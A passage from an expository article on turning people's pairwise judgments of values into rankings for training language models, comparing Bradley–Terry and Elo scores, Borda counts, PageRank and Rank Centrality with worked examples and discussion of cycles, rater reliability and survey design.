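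Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several orderings, each of them consistent. In their *mixture Bradley–Terry model*, the respondent first picks ordering k with probability π<sub>k</sub>. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α<sub>k</sub>, and otherwise chooses by the Bradley–Terry scores of that ordering. The chance that i beats j under ordering k is therefore

α<sub>k</sub>/2 + (1 − α<sub>k</sub>) / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>ik</sub> − θ<sub>jk</sub>)</sup>),

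where θ<sub>ik</sub> is the score of item i in ordering k. The researchers allowed up to five orderings and summarised the result as an effective number, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out.

For the human Moral Machine answers, the effective number of orderings was about 2.6. One ordering, with 59 percent of the weight, put children and pregnant women ahead of executives and criminals. Another, with 26 percent, put law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, ahead of children and pregnant women. The remaining 15 percent went to a third ordering that resembled neither. For the language models on the same cases, the effective number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The mixture usually predicted answers on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ordering did, so the extra orderings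 are unlikely to merely fit noise.

A good fit shows that several consistent orderings are enough to produce much of the intransitivity, but not that each ordering is a set of values. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's judgments of city populations took about three orderings, even though only one ordering is correct. Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city, but two of the orderings ranked it third and the dominant one ranked it forty-first. The researchers call this structured confusion. A survey of values has no equivalent of census data to check the answers against, so a developer could easily mistake such confusion for a moral outlook.

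The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced a single ordering, even though the transitivity test was significant. A single Bradley–Terry ordering cannot violate strong transitivity, so those violations must have another source. Chawla and colleagues name one possible source, correlated errors between similar items, which can look like a mixture.

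A further difficulty with human data is that vote totals do not determine who holds which ranking. The three votes on A, B and C could come from the 20 consistent people described earlier, six of whom put B first. They could also come from nine people who rank the values A > B > C, three who rank them B > C > A, five who rank them C > A > B, and three who rank them C > B > A, in which case only three put B first. Telling the two groups apart requires either a statistical model's assumptions or answers linked to individuals. Likewise, the 59 percent in the Moral Machine result is a share of comparisons, and the same person may have contributed to more than one ordering. Any plan to train separate models on the recovered groups has to account for this ambiguity.

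### Whether people repeat their moral judgments

The number of cycles that come from error depends on how reliably people answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured this reliability for moral judgments in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). They asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in six dilemmas, then asked again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Some people moved from one side of the scale to the other: 16 percent in the dilemma known as shark, 20 percent in gas and 10 percent in footbridge.

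These figures give a rough benchmark for cycles. Suppose someone has a consistent ranking but answers each question wrongly with probability e. If they answer the same question twice, their answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If they judge all three sides of a triangle, they produce a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is half as often. Reversals of 10 to 20 percent would thus lead to cycles on 5 to 10 percent of triples. That is about the rate in the studies of students' motives, so random errors could explain it without circular values. The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. There will be fewer cycles if the values at the two ends of a triple are easy to tell apart.

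A changed answer isn't always an error. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, a 2025 interview study, asked people to reason aloud about which patient should receive a kidney. Four changed their minds about whether some feature mattered while explaining their reasoning. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. In a survey about wisdom, the second answer may well be the better one, so a developer who excludes people for changing their answers could lose those who thought hardest.

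*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings used to train language models do not reflect real preferences. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The paper also examines harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which had 100 people rate 150 prompts. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

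Their most striking result, that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6 percent of prompts, probably overstates the effect of filtering. The paper's appendix describes repeated samples of five raters per prompt. Compared with samples from all raters, the majority label changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when samples came from only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from only the less consistent half. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the reported figure seems to combine the two. Removing the inconsistent raters would then account for 17 flips, or 11 percent.

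The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because it compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater who noticed the differences within a theme would look inconsistent. A fairer estimate of the damage from unreliable raters would use only repeated or equivalent prompts, and compare the flips with those from dropping a random half of the raters.

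The more consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, which is the finding that matters most for a vote on values. Random errors shrink a majority, but in the long run they can reverse it only if one side errs more often than the other. Suppose 12 of 20 people really judge A wiser than C but answer the wrong way a fifth of the time, while the other eight always answer as they believe. A can then expect only 9.6 votes, so C will tend to win the arrow even though only eight people believe C is wiser.

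### What to check before believing a cycle

The easiest first step is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and say that judging one person's reliability takes 15 to 20 repeats. Someone who reads three stories cannot provide that many, but a few repeats from each of many participants will give an average reversal rate. If 12 percent of answers reverse, error alone should make about 6 percent of the triangles in individuals' answers circular. If 15 percent were circular, there would need to be another explanation.

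A cycle may also come from the order in which the stories present the values. With stories in both directions, the developer can tally each direction separately, much as Chawla and colleagues repeated their test within each order. If C wins only in stories that end with C, the developer has no reason to draw the arrow.

Wording needs a separate check, because a story can favour one value whichever direction it runs. In the harm ratings, two requests for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems differed only in their technical vocabulary, and 24 percent of people rated them more than 30 points apart. To check for this, a second writer or a different language model can write new stories about the same three pairs in the same context. If the cycle disappears in the new versions, the stories probably differed in some detail that mattered to readers.

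A cycle that remains after these checks may still come from combining groups with different but consistent rankings. The developer can look for such groups by tallying votes within subgroups, such as religious and non-religious participants, but should choose the subgroups in advance. Even if everyone answered by coin toss, both subgroups would have consistent rankings 56 percent of the time, so someone who keeps trying different divisions will soon find one that seems to explain the cycle.

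Only then is a formal test worth running, and it needs new votes. A survey with many triangles will contain some cycles by chance, so the votes that revealed a cycle can't also confirm it. Each of the three majorities has to pass the test separately, because the cycle depends on all of them. In the running example, none would pass at the usual 5 percent level. Even A's 14–6 win over B narrowly misses, because if the population were evenly split, A would still get at least 14 of the 20 votes 5.8 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true 55–45 majority for C over A, the developer would need about 620 votes on that pair. If each participant judged all three pairs, that would take more people than the American trial recruited for its entire graph, so it makes sense only for a cycle among the leading values. If C and A are still nearly level after 620 votes, the developer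 should leave out the arrow between them and treat the two values as on a par or the population as evenly divided.

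## Ranking with Bradley–Terry and Elo scores

A developer who has checked the cycles, or has too few votes to check them, still has to turn the votes into something to train on. Developers usually give each value a score and rank the values by score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this with a *reward model*, which is trained on people's comparisons to give every answer a number. A score model always returns an order, even when the majorities form a cycle. In the running example, it puts B first, although A beat B by 14 to 6.

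### The model and its likelihood

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The model gives each value a positive strength π, and the chance that A beats B is

p<sub>AB</sub> = π<sub>A</sub> / (π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub>).

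A value three times as strong as another wins three out of four comparisons. The score s is the logarithm of the strength π, which gives the earlier formula in terms of score differences.

Fitting the scores means maximising the probability of the recorded votes. The 14–6 vote on A and B contributes p<sub>AB</sub><sup>14</sup>(1 − p<sub>AB</sub>)<sup>6</sup>, and the other five pairs contribute similar factors. The logarithm of the whole product is

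Σ w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> − Σ n<sub>ij</sub> log(exp s<sub>i</sub> + exp s<sub>j</sub>),

where w<sub>i</sub> is the total number of votes that value i won, n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of votes on the pair i and j, and the second sum runs over pairs. Apart from the number of votes on each pair, the only thing about the data that matters is each value's total. At the best fit, every value's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

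For the running example, the best-fitting scores are 1.14 for B, 0.98 for A, 0.93 for C and 0 for D. Only the differences between scores matter, so setting D to 0 is a convention.

| Pair | Share of votes | Share predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 46% |
| B over C | 60% | 55% |
| C over A | 55% | 49% |
| A over D | 55% | 73% |
| B over D | 95% | 76% |
| C over D | 70% | 72% |

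The predictions give the wrong majority winner for two of the three pairs in the cycle. They match A's total of 34 wins, but with too few against B and too many against D.

### What fitting does to a cycle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth explain, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction:

p<sub>AB</sub> × p<sub>BC</sub> × p<sub>CA</sub> = p<sub>AC</sub> × p<sub>CB</sub> × p<sub>BA</sub>.

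In the running example, the product on the left is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.55, or 0.231, and the one on the right is 0.054. The votes favour one direction by more than four to one, and under the model, that imbalance can only be due to chance. The imbalance was starker in May's class, where 17 students gave one of the two possible cycles and none gave the other. If each student had answered from a Bradley–Terry model, whether or not they shared the same scores, the two cycles would have turned up about equally often.

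Because only the totals matter, shifting votes can remove a cycle without changing the scores. Suppose three of A's votes against B go to B instead, three of B's votes against C go to C, and three of C's votes against A go to A. A, B and C each lose three votes and gain three, so the Bradley–Terry scores stay the same, with B on top. But now A beats B by 11 to 9, C beats B by 11 to 9, and A beats C by 12 to 8, while the results against D are unchanged. These majorities contain no cycle and rank the values A, C, B, D.

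Whether the scores should cancel out a cycle depends on what caused it. If people agree on an order and some of them made mistakes, the circular part of the votes is noise and should cancel. If the cycle comes from a change of context, from parity, or from groups with different rankings, the scores average over a difference that the developer might have wanted to know about, and the output doesn't show that the difference exists.

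### Total wins and the Borda count

When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of total wins. A value with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins, and the fitted model's predicted wins equal the actual wins. In the running example, B has 37 wins (6 + 12 + 19), A has 34, C has 33 and D has 16.

The *Borda count*, a much older voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, would give the same result. Each voter ranks all the options, and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, so each point corresponds to one win in a pairwise comparison. If 20 people had each ranked all four values and their rankings had produced the vote table, the Borda totals would also be 37, 34, 33 and 16. A developer who fits Bradley–Terry scores to a complete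 and evenly sampled survey is therefore ranking the values by Borda count, perhaps without meaning to.

The Borda count can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives an example with five labelers and three answers, here called A, B and C. Two labelers prefer A to B and B to C, and the other three prefer C to A and A to B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two. But A gets 7 points, C gets 6 and B gets 2, so a fitted reward model gives A the highest reward. A language model trained hard enough on that reward would always answer A, even though a majority prefers C.

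The order also depends on values that have no chance of winning. Without D, the win totals in the running example are A 23, C 19 and B 18, so B drops from first place to last. B's lead came entirely from its 19–1 result against D, the weakest value in the set. Counting that result is defensible, since it shows that hardly anybody thinks D is wiser than B. But in a values survey, which weak values are in the pool depends partly on who happened to take part and how well the software merged duplicates. Suppose the software missed a second copy of D, and people voted on the copy just as they did on the original. B would then have 56 wins, C 47 and A 45, so A would fall from second place to third.

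### Elo ratings and the order of the votes

Elo ratings use the same model but process the votes one at a time. Arpad Elo designed them for chess. If R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the current ratings, A's expected chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>),

and after the vote A's new rating is

R<sub>A</sub> + K(S − p),

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and K sets the size of the steps. Suppose B stands at 1,100, D stands at 900 and K is 32. B's expected chance is 0.76. If B wins, it gains 32 × 0.24, or 7.7 points. If D wins, B loses 24.3 points, because that result was more surprising.

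Each Elo update adjusts the scores slightly to make the latest vote more probable. Over many votes the ratings settle near the Bradley–Terry scores but keep fluctuating, and recent votes count for more than old ones. The order of the votes therefore affects the result even when there is no cycle, and it can decide the winner when there is one.

If values A, B and C each start with an Elo score of 1,000 and the votes are A over B, then B over C, then C over A, C ends at 1,000.8, B at 1,000.7 and A at 998.5. The winner of the last vote finishes first, so starting the same cycle with B over C puts A on top, and starting it with C over A puts B on top.

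Gaps of two points hardly matter, but they grow if the votes arrive in blocks, as when a developer finishes one pair before starting the next. A long block of votes on one pair pulls those two ratings toward the gap that fits that pair alone. Suppose the blocks are long, the steps are small and the vote shares are those of the running example, with D left out. If the blocks run A–B, B–C, C–A, the final order is C, B, A, with C 35 points above A. If they run B–C, C–A, A–B, the final order is A, C, B, with A 147 points above B. Shuffling the votes removes most of this effect, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once removes it completely, so there is little reason to use Elo for a survey that has already ended.

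### Which pairs people compared

Even when all the votes are fitted together, the scores can also depend on how often each pair is compared. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, studied where Elo ratings settle when each pair has a fixed chance of coming up and a fixed chance of going either way. As long as the pairs connect all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the next vote produces no change on average. These ratings are also the Bradley–Terry fit. They are the same however often each pair comes up if each player can be given a score so that the true log odds for every pair equal the difference between the two players' scores. Otherwise, at least two ways of choosing pairs lead to different final ratings.

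The proof uses designs with no loops, so a single path links each pair of players. In such a design the ratings reproduce the odds on every link exactly, and the gap between two distant players is the sum of the log odds along the path. If the odds don't fit a set of scores, different paths between the same two players give different sums. This can happen without a cycle of preferences. In the running example, A, B and D form no cycle, but the odds among them still don't fit a set of scores.

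When comparisons form a cycle, the choice of which pairs to compare can determine the winner. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes three equal groups of annotators who rank answers A, B and C as Condorcet's three voters ranked X, Y and Z. If the data compare A with B and B with C but not A with C, the fitted rewards put A first, B second and C third, and a model that maximises reward always gives answer A. Leaving out a different pair can put B or C first. The odds of two to one for A over B and for B over C multiply to four to one for A over C, so the fitted rewards also imply that 80 percent of annotators prefer A to C, when only a third do.

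This can happen even when every pair has been compared. Suppose the developer in the running example asks 100 people, instead of 20, to compare A and B. The split is still 70 to 30, and the other five pairs keep their 20 votes. The best-fitting scores are now 1.32 for A, 0.93 for C, 0.82 for B and 0 for D. B has dropped from first to third, although the percentages for every pair are unchanged. The extra votes give A's win over B more weight in the fit and B's win over D less. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, extra votes on one pair would make the scores more precise without systematically shifting them.

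An adaptive survey creates a feedback loop, because it uses the current ratings to choose the pairs whose results then update the ratings. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan suggest that this loop explains why other researchers found that Elo ratings may never settle under adaptive pairing. If every pair has votes, a developer who chooses pairs adaptively can at least refit the scores with every pair weighted equally and see whether the order changes.

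### What a single score can represent

Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another way of assigning scores does not solve the problem of cycles, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Kaizhao Liu and colleagues require only that a reward model give a higher reward, by any margin, to whichever of two answers a majority prefers. In their first theorem, they prove that, if no vote is tied, such a reward model exists exactly when the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities form a ranking, and any scores that decrease down the ranking meet the requirement.

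The theorem establishes which rewards exist, but not whether a developer will find them. The comparisons from the five labelers above form no cycle, so a suitable reward exists, but the fitted Bradley–Terry scores don't match it. Removing cycles from a moral graph therefore does not guarantee that fitted scores will agree with its arrows.

Their second result concerns how often cycles occur. They use the *Luce model*, in which each option has a weight and each labeler builds a ranking by drawing a first choice with probability proportional to weight, then a second from what is left, and so on. Labelers draw independently from the same weights. With at least three labelers and weights that stay between two fixed positive limits, the chance of at least one cycle among n options is at least

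1 − c<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−c<sub>2</sub>n</sup>,

where c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are positive constants that depend on the number of labelers and the limits. The chance therefore approaches one as options are added.

For example, suppose there are three labelers and all rankings are equally likely. For any three options, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. If we divide 85 options into 28 separate triples, with one option left over, the triples are independent, so the chance that none is a cycle is (17/18)<sup>28</sup>, or about 20 percent. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore about 80 percent, even before counting the many triples that overlap with these.

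This probably does not describe a short list of curated values. For six values, which make two separate triples, the same argument guarantees only an 11 percent chance of a cycle. The theorem keeps the number of labelers fixed while the number of options grows. The paper's simulations, which check a related result about Condorcet winners, use 3 to 6 labelers and 100 to 400 options. One option has up to 1.65 times the weight of each of the others, which are all equal. That setup may suit a language model, which can produce endless answers of similar quality, but a developer with a shortlist has few options and perhaps hundreds of voters.

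In the Luce model, if two options have weights in the ratio 3 to 2, 60 percent of people prefer the heavier one on average. A majority of five labelers will favour the lighter option 32 percent of the time, but a majority of 101 will do so only 2 percent of the time. As voters are added, majorities increasingly match the order of the weights and the cycles disappear, except among options of equal weight. Many of the cycles in the theorem are therefore sampling errors that more votes would remove.

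Real voters are also not independent draws from one set of weights. Three groups with different rankings can produce a cycle that persists however many people vote, while voters who agree on where the values sit along a left-to-right line may produce no cycle. Curation also has mixed effects, because it shortens the list but may leave the values that people find hardest to separate. The American trial, with its many values and few votes, resembles the theorem's setting more than a shortlist would. For a shortlist, the first theorem matters as soon as there is a cycle, but the second is little help in predicting whether there will be one.

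### Scores with a cyclic part

Since one number per value cannot represent a cycle, several researchers have added more numbers. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that real games tend to have both a transitive and a cyclic part, and describes a "multidimensional Elo" that can express both. For language models, the best-known version is the General Preference Model. It gives each answer a vector v and sets the log odds that answer i beats answer j at

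v<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>Wv<sub>j</sub>,

where W is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that swapping i and j reverses the sign. In two dimensions, with the simplest choice of W, this is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three vectors of length one, spaced evenly around a circle, therefore beat each other in turn, each with a probability of 70 percent.

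This handles rock, paper, scissors but has trouble with a fourth option that beats all three. In two dimensions an option beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and the members of a cycle are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions make such a winner possible for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle that leaves no room for one. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score r back in:

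log odds that i beats j = (r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>) + v<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>Wv<sub>j</sub>.

An option with a high enough r beats every other option, whatever the vectors are. In the running example, a low r would rank D below A, B and C, while the vectors would represent the cycle among those three.

Huang and colleagues compared the three models on RewardBench 2, a test in which a reward model mostly has to pick the best of four answers. They trained each on two language models:

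| Average accuracy | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, best version | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, best version | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The gains over the better of the two older models are 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points, but they are not uniform. On mathematics questions with Llama, the best hybrid version scored 60.11 percent, below Bradley–Terry's 64.48. The details of the design also matter about as much as the cyclic part. When Huang and colleagues stopped forcing the vectors to have length one, a larger hybrid version on Llama rose from 70.67 to 71.25 percent, higher than every version that kept all its parts.

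These gains are also weak evidence about cycles. Most questions on RewardBench 2 have a right answer, and a model with extra parameters might do better on them for other reasons. The theory requires the vectors for a purely cyclic part to average to zero. They did not, and Huang and colleagues accept that the vectors may have picked up some of the ranking. A more direct test used artificial data in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The hybrid model learned the fourth answer's dominance faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and was more accurate in the end. The two-dimensional General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle.

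For a values survey, the added flexibility has drawbacks. If the vectors can have any length, a score and a two-dimensional vector for each value can reproduce all six vote shares in the running example exactly, including the 11–9 results that may be luck, so the model smooths out none of the noise. It also gives the developer no winner among A, B and C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), which proposes similar scores, acknowledges that they are harder to interpret than a single rating when the results aren't transitive. The developer can rank by r alone, which drops the cyclic part again, or feed all the predictions into a method that doesn't need a ranking, such as Nash learning.

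### Scores for values and moral acts

Researchers use Elo ratings to describe what language models value. *LitmusValues*, a 2026 benchmark, presents safety-related scenarios in which values conflict and turns a model's choices into an Elo-style ranking. Zhang and colleagues used the adaptive scheduler described earlier to rate moral acts for ten language models, with about 15 comparisons per act. When they averaged the ratings by kind of moral concern, acts related to authority ranked highest in eight of the ten models, and acts related to sanctity ranked lowest in all ten.

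The sum of the ratings of two single acts explained 73 percent of the variation in judgments of people described by both acts. But a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong was rated 35 points higher on average than a person with two minor virtues, although the sums were nearly equal. That gap corresponds to a 55 percent chance of winning a comparison, so the effect is small, but it appeared in every model. A developer who trains on scores for single values should expect a similar problem, because scores from one-on-one comparisons may not show how much each value should count when several bear on the same answer.

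Some of the ratings also rest on little evidence, which the numbers don't show. Zhang and colleagues built their two-act descriptions from 20 of the acts. In 24 of the 200 combinations of model and act, the act had won or lost every one of its comparisons. As Ford's condition implies, a Bradley–Terry fit would have sent those scores to infinity. Elo gave them ordinary-looking numbers because the comparisons ended before the ratings could rise or fall further. The researchers checked that their result held without these acts, and anyone reporting Elo ratings from a values survey should do the same.

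### The case for scores

Despite these problems, scores have a strong practical advantage when data are sparse. The American trial had too few votes to cover even half of its pairs. But a Bradley–Terry model of 85 values has only 84 numbers to estimate, and 1,500 judgments would provide almost 18 votes for each. The votes don't have to be spread evenly across pairs, and many pairs can have none.

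It can do this because it uses indirect evidence. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth describe an argument by the mathematician Thomas Jech for comparing A with C when each has met only B. Jech counts A as the winner if A beats B and B beats C, counts C as the winner if both results go the other way, and otherwise reserves judgment. The odds for A over C are then the odds for A over B multiplied by the odds for B over C, as the Bradley–Terry model implies. Jech thought this was the one correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth find a little bold. In the running example, this method gives A odds of 3.5 to 1 over C, or 78 percent, whereas A got 45 percent of the votes when people compared the two directly. Using indirect evidence is sensible when direct votes are missing, but it is a poor reason to overrule them when they exist.

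Scores also come with estimates of their uncertainty, which makes them more useful than a bare order. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the 120 votes in the table measure the gap between A and B as precisely as about 38 direct votes would, nearly twice the 20 that people cast. The scores give the order B, A, C, D, but B's lead over A is only half a standard error, so the data don't settle which ranks higher. A, B and C are each more than two and a half standard errors above D.

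These intervals account for sampling error in the votes but not for error in the model. The 95 percent interval for A's chance of beating B is 31 to 62 percent, but A won 70 percent of the votes between them. A developer who reports scores should therefore show each pair's predicted vote share beside the actual share, as in the first table of this section, and refit the model without the weakest values.

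The standard Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, so it can't represent "not sure" answers. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists several extensions that do. Using one of these is better than discarding the answers, because a pair with many ties may be a case of parity, and two values can get nearly equal scores either because many people were unsure or because people were evenly split.

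With those checks, the running example supports dropping D but not choosing B over A, because removing D or adding more votes on A and B in the same proportions reverses that order.

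## Ranking with PageRank and other graph centralities

Klingefjord and colleagues turned each majority into an arrow and ranked the values with PageRank, instead of fitting scores to individual votes. PageRank is a *centrality measure*, a rule that scores each point in a network by how the arrows connect it to the others. This method ignores the size of the majorities, so C's 11–9 win over A counts as much as B's 19–1 win over D. But beating a high-scoring value can raise a value's score more than beating a low-scoring one. A Bradley–Terry fit to a complete and evenly sampled survey does not distinguish between wins by the opponent's score.

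### A random walk toward wiser values

Imagine a walker who starts at a randomly chosen value and follows an arrow to one that a majority judged wiser, then follows another arrow from there, and so on. Where several arrows lead away from a value, the walker picks one at random. Now and then the walker gives up the trail and restarts at a random value. A value's PageRank score is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run:

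PR(v) = α × Σ PR(u)/out(u) + (1 − α)/n.

The sum runs over every value u with an arrow to v, out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and n is the number of values. The *damping factor* α is the chance of following an arrow instead of restarting, and 0.85 is a common choice.

The restarts keep the walker from getting stuck in a cycle and limit how far support travels. Each step passes on 85 percent of a value's score, so about half is left after four steps. A developer who distrusts long chains of judgments can lower α.

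### Why support should travel

Klingefjord and colleagues compare PageRank to recruiting for an unusual job. One could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate, or ask everyone to refer the best person they know and follow the referrals. The second method should do better, because each referral leads to someone better placed to make the next one.

In a referral network, the person recommended at one step makes the recommendation at the next, but in a moral graph, the arrow from A to D comes from people who read a story about moving from A to D. They need not hold A themselves, or know more than the people who judged A wiser than B. So deference to better judges can't justify passing B's support through A to D. That requires the judgments themselves to be transitive, which Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge assuming.

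Their main evidence that PageRank finds wiser values comes from the question about abortion. A language model searched the interviews and found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 percent of the conversations. As the researchers added arrows from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly.

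So the two methods can rank values differently on real data, and here the difference was in the direction the researchers hoped for. But this example covers only one value. Whenever two methods produce different rankings, some values place higher under one of them. A fairer test would compare the average rise of all 20 values with that of values from people without the experience. According to the paper's abstract, expert values "often" rise to the top, but one case can't establish this. Having faced a decision also doesn't guarantee wisdom about it, and most of the 60 conversations led to some other value.

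A broader finding is that 89 percent of participants thought their value's position was fair, but the paper describes this result in three ways. The abstract says they thought the final graph was fair. An appendix says people whose value was judged less wise endorsed the winning value over their own. In the survey, participants judged only their value's place between its two neighbours.

That result supports the arrows on either side of a participant's value. It is little evidence about PageRank, since a neighbour need not be the winner, and another rule could rank the values differently using the same arrows. The study also had no comparison group. The researchers could have shown some participants the two neighbours in swapped positions. If most of them had still called the arrangement fair, the 89 percent would mostly reflect politeness.

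### The running example

The majorities in the vote table produce six arrows. Three form the cycle, from B to A, A to C and C to B, and the other three lead from D to A, B and C. With α at 0.85, A, B and C tie. The table also shows what would have happened if the survey had compared D with only one of them.

| D compared with | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.038 |
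| A only | 0.333 | 0.310 | 0.320 | 0.038 |
| B only | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.310 | 0.038 |
| C only | 0.310 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.038 |

Whichever value beat D ranks first. No arrow leads to D, so the walker reaches it only by restarting, and then moves on to a value that beat it. If D has lost to only one value, that value gets all the support D can pass on. The gaps between scores are small, but they decide which value a developer trains on. The choice of which pairs to compare determines the winner here, even though no votes changed and D is the weakest value in the set.

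Making restarts extremely rare removes this effect. *PageRank as a Weak Tournament Solution* (Brandt and Fischer, 2007) defines the winners as the options with the highest score as α approaches 1. D's score then falls to zero, and A, B and C tie at a third each, whichever of them D was compared with. The arbitrary winner is gone, but the method doesn't identify a better one. It also gives nearly every value below the top cycle a score close to zero, so it is no use for ranking those values.

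Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the arrows in their graph's one cycle when they aggregated it. Doing the same in the running example leaves only the arrows from D. If D was compared with all three other values, those three still tie. If D was compared only with A, the usual web version of PageRank gives A 0.381 and each of the other three values 0.206. Deleting the cycle's arrows therefore increases A's lead from about 0.01 to 0.175, even though the developer has discarded the votes among the three leading values and kept only a single 11–9 result against the weakest one.

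Deleting cycles also creates *sinks*, values with no arrows leading away from them, where a walker gets stuck. For web pages, the usual solution is to jump to a random page, but when choosing the wisest value, this can pick the wrong winner. Suppose five values lead only to X, and X leads to two wiser values, Y and Z. If each of the five scores 1, X scores 1 + 5 × 0.85 = 5.25, while Y and Z each score 1 + 0.85 × 5.25/2 = 3.23. X wins, although majorities judged both Y and Z wiser. If X had led only to Y, Y would have won with 5.46, so X wins only because a second value was also judged wiser than it.

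Brandt and Fischer avoid this by having the walker stay at an unbeaten value, or sink. If the walker stays there until the next restart, Y and Z score 21.5 each and X still scores 5.25. Any moral graph without cycles has at least one sink, so a developer who removes the cycles should check how the software treats sinks before trusting its winners.

### Rank Centrality

A random walk can also use the size of the majorities. In Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, the chance of moving from value i to value j is

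P<sub>ij</sub> = (share of votes for j over i) / d,

where d is the largest number of opponents that any value has met. With the remaining probability, the walker stays put. In the running example d is 3. From B, the walker considers A, C or D with equal probability, then moves to A with probability 0.7, to C with probability 0.4 or to D with probability 0.05. Overall the walker stays at B 62 percent of the time, but stays at D only 27 percent of the time. PageRank makes the walker leave any beaten value, however narrowly it lost. Under Rank Centrality a value that rarely loses keeps the walker longer.

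On the full table, the long-run shares are 0.312 for B, 0.308 for A, 0.273 for C and 0.107 for D. The order is the same as under Bradley–Terry, but B is barely ahead of A. The Bradley–Terry strengths, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.335 for B, 0.286 for A, 0.272 for C and 0.107 for D. A does better on the random walk because it won 14 votes against B, the highest-scoring value, whereas over half of B's wins came against D. Removing D still moves B from first to last, with shares of 0.400 for A, 0.317 for C and 0.282 for B.

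Because the method uses vote shares, asking 100 people about A and B instead of 20 leaves the result unchanged if the split is still 70 to 30. The same change moved B from first to third in the Bradley–Terry fit. But a pair with two votes counts as much as a pair with 200. When Negahban and colleagues applied the method to the 2002 NASCAR season, the two top-ranked drivers had each entered only one race. They suggest adding ε imaginary votes in each direction to every compared pair, with ε = 1 as a reasonable default.

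Rank Centrality also differs from PageRank in how it handles a poorly connected value. If D had been compared only with A, the order of A, B and C would be the same as if D were absent, because the comparison between A and D carries no information about B or C. D itself would come second, with 0.247 to A's 0.302, because it lost only narrowly to A. That is a poor estimate, but it affects only D, while under PageRank the same gap in coverage distorts the order of the leaders.

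The method has a guarantee that PageRank lacks. If the votes come from a Bradley–Terry model and the pairs connect all the items, Negahban and colleagues prove that the scores approach the true strengths as votes accumulate. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair and grows when the network has bottlenecks, which slow the walker's movement between parts. If pairs are chosen at random, the number of pairs needed grows slightly faster than n log n, where n is the number of items. For 85 values, n log n is 378 before any constants, while the American trial had 100 arrows.

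The result is unique if the compared pairs connect all the values and each pair has votes both ways. As with Bradley–Terry scores, the developer therefore needs the individual answers and stories in both directions.

### Which axioms suit wisdom judgments

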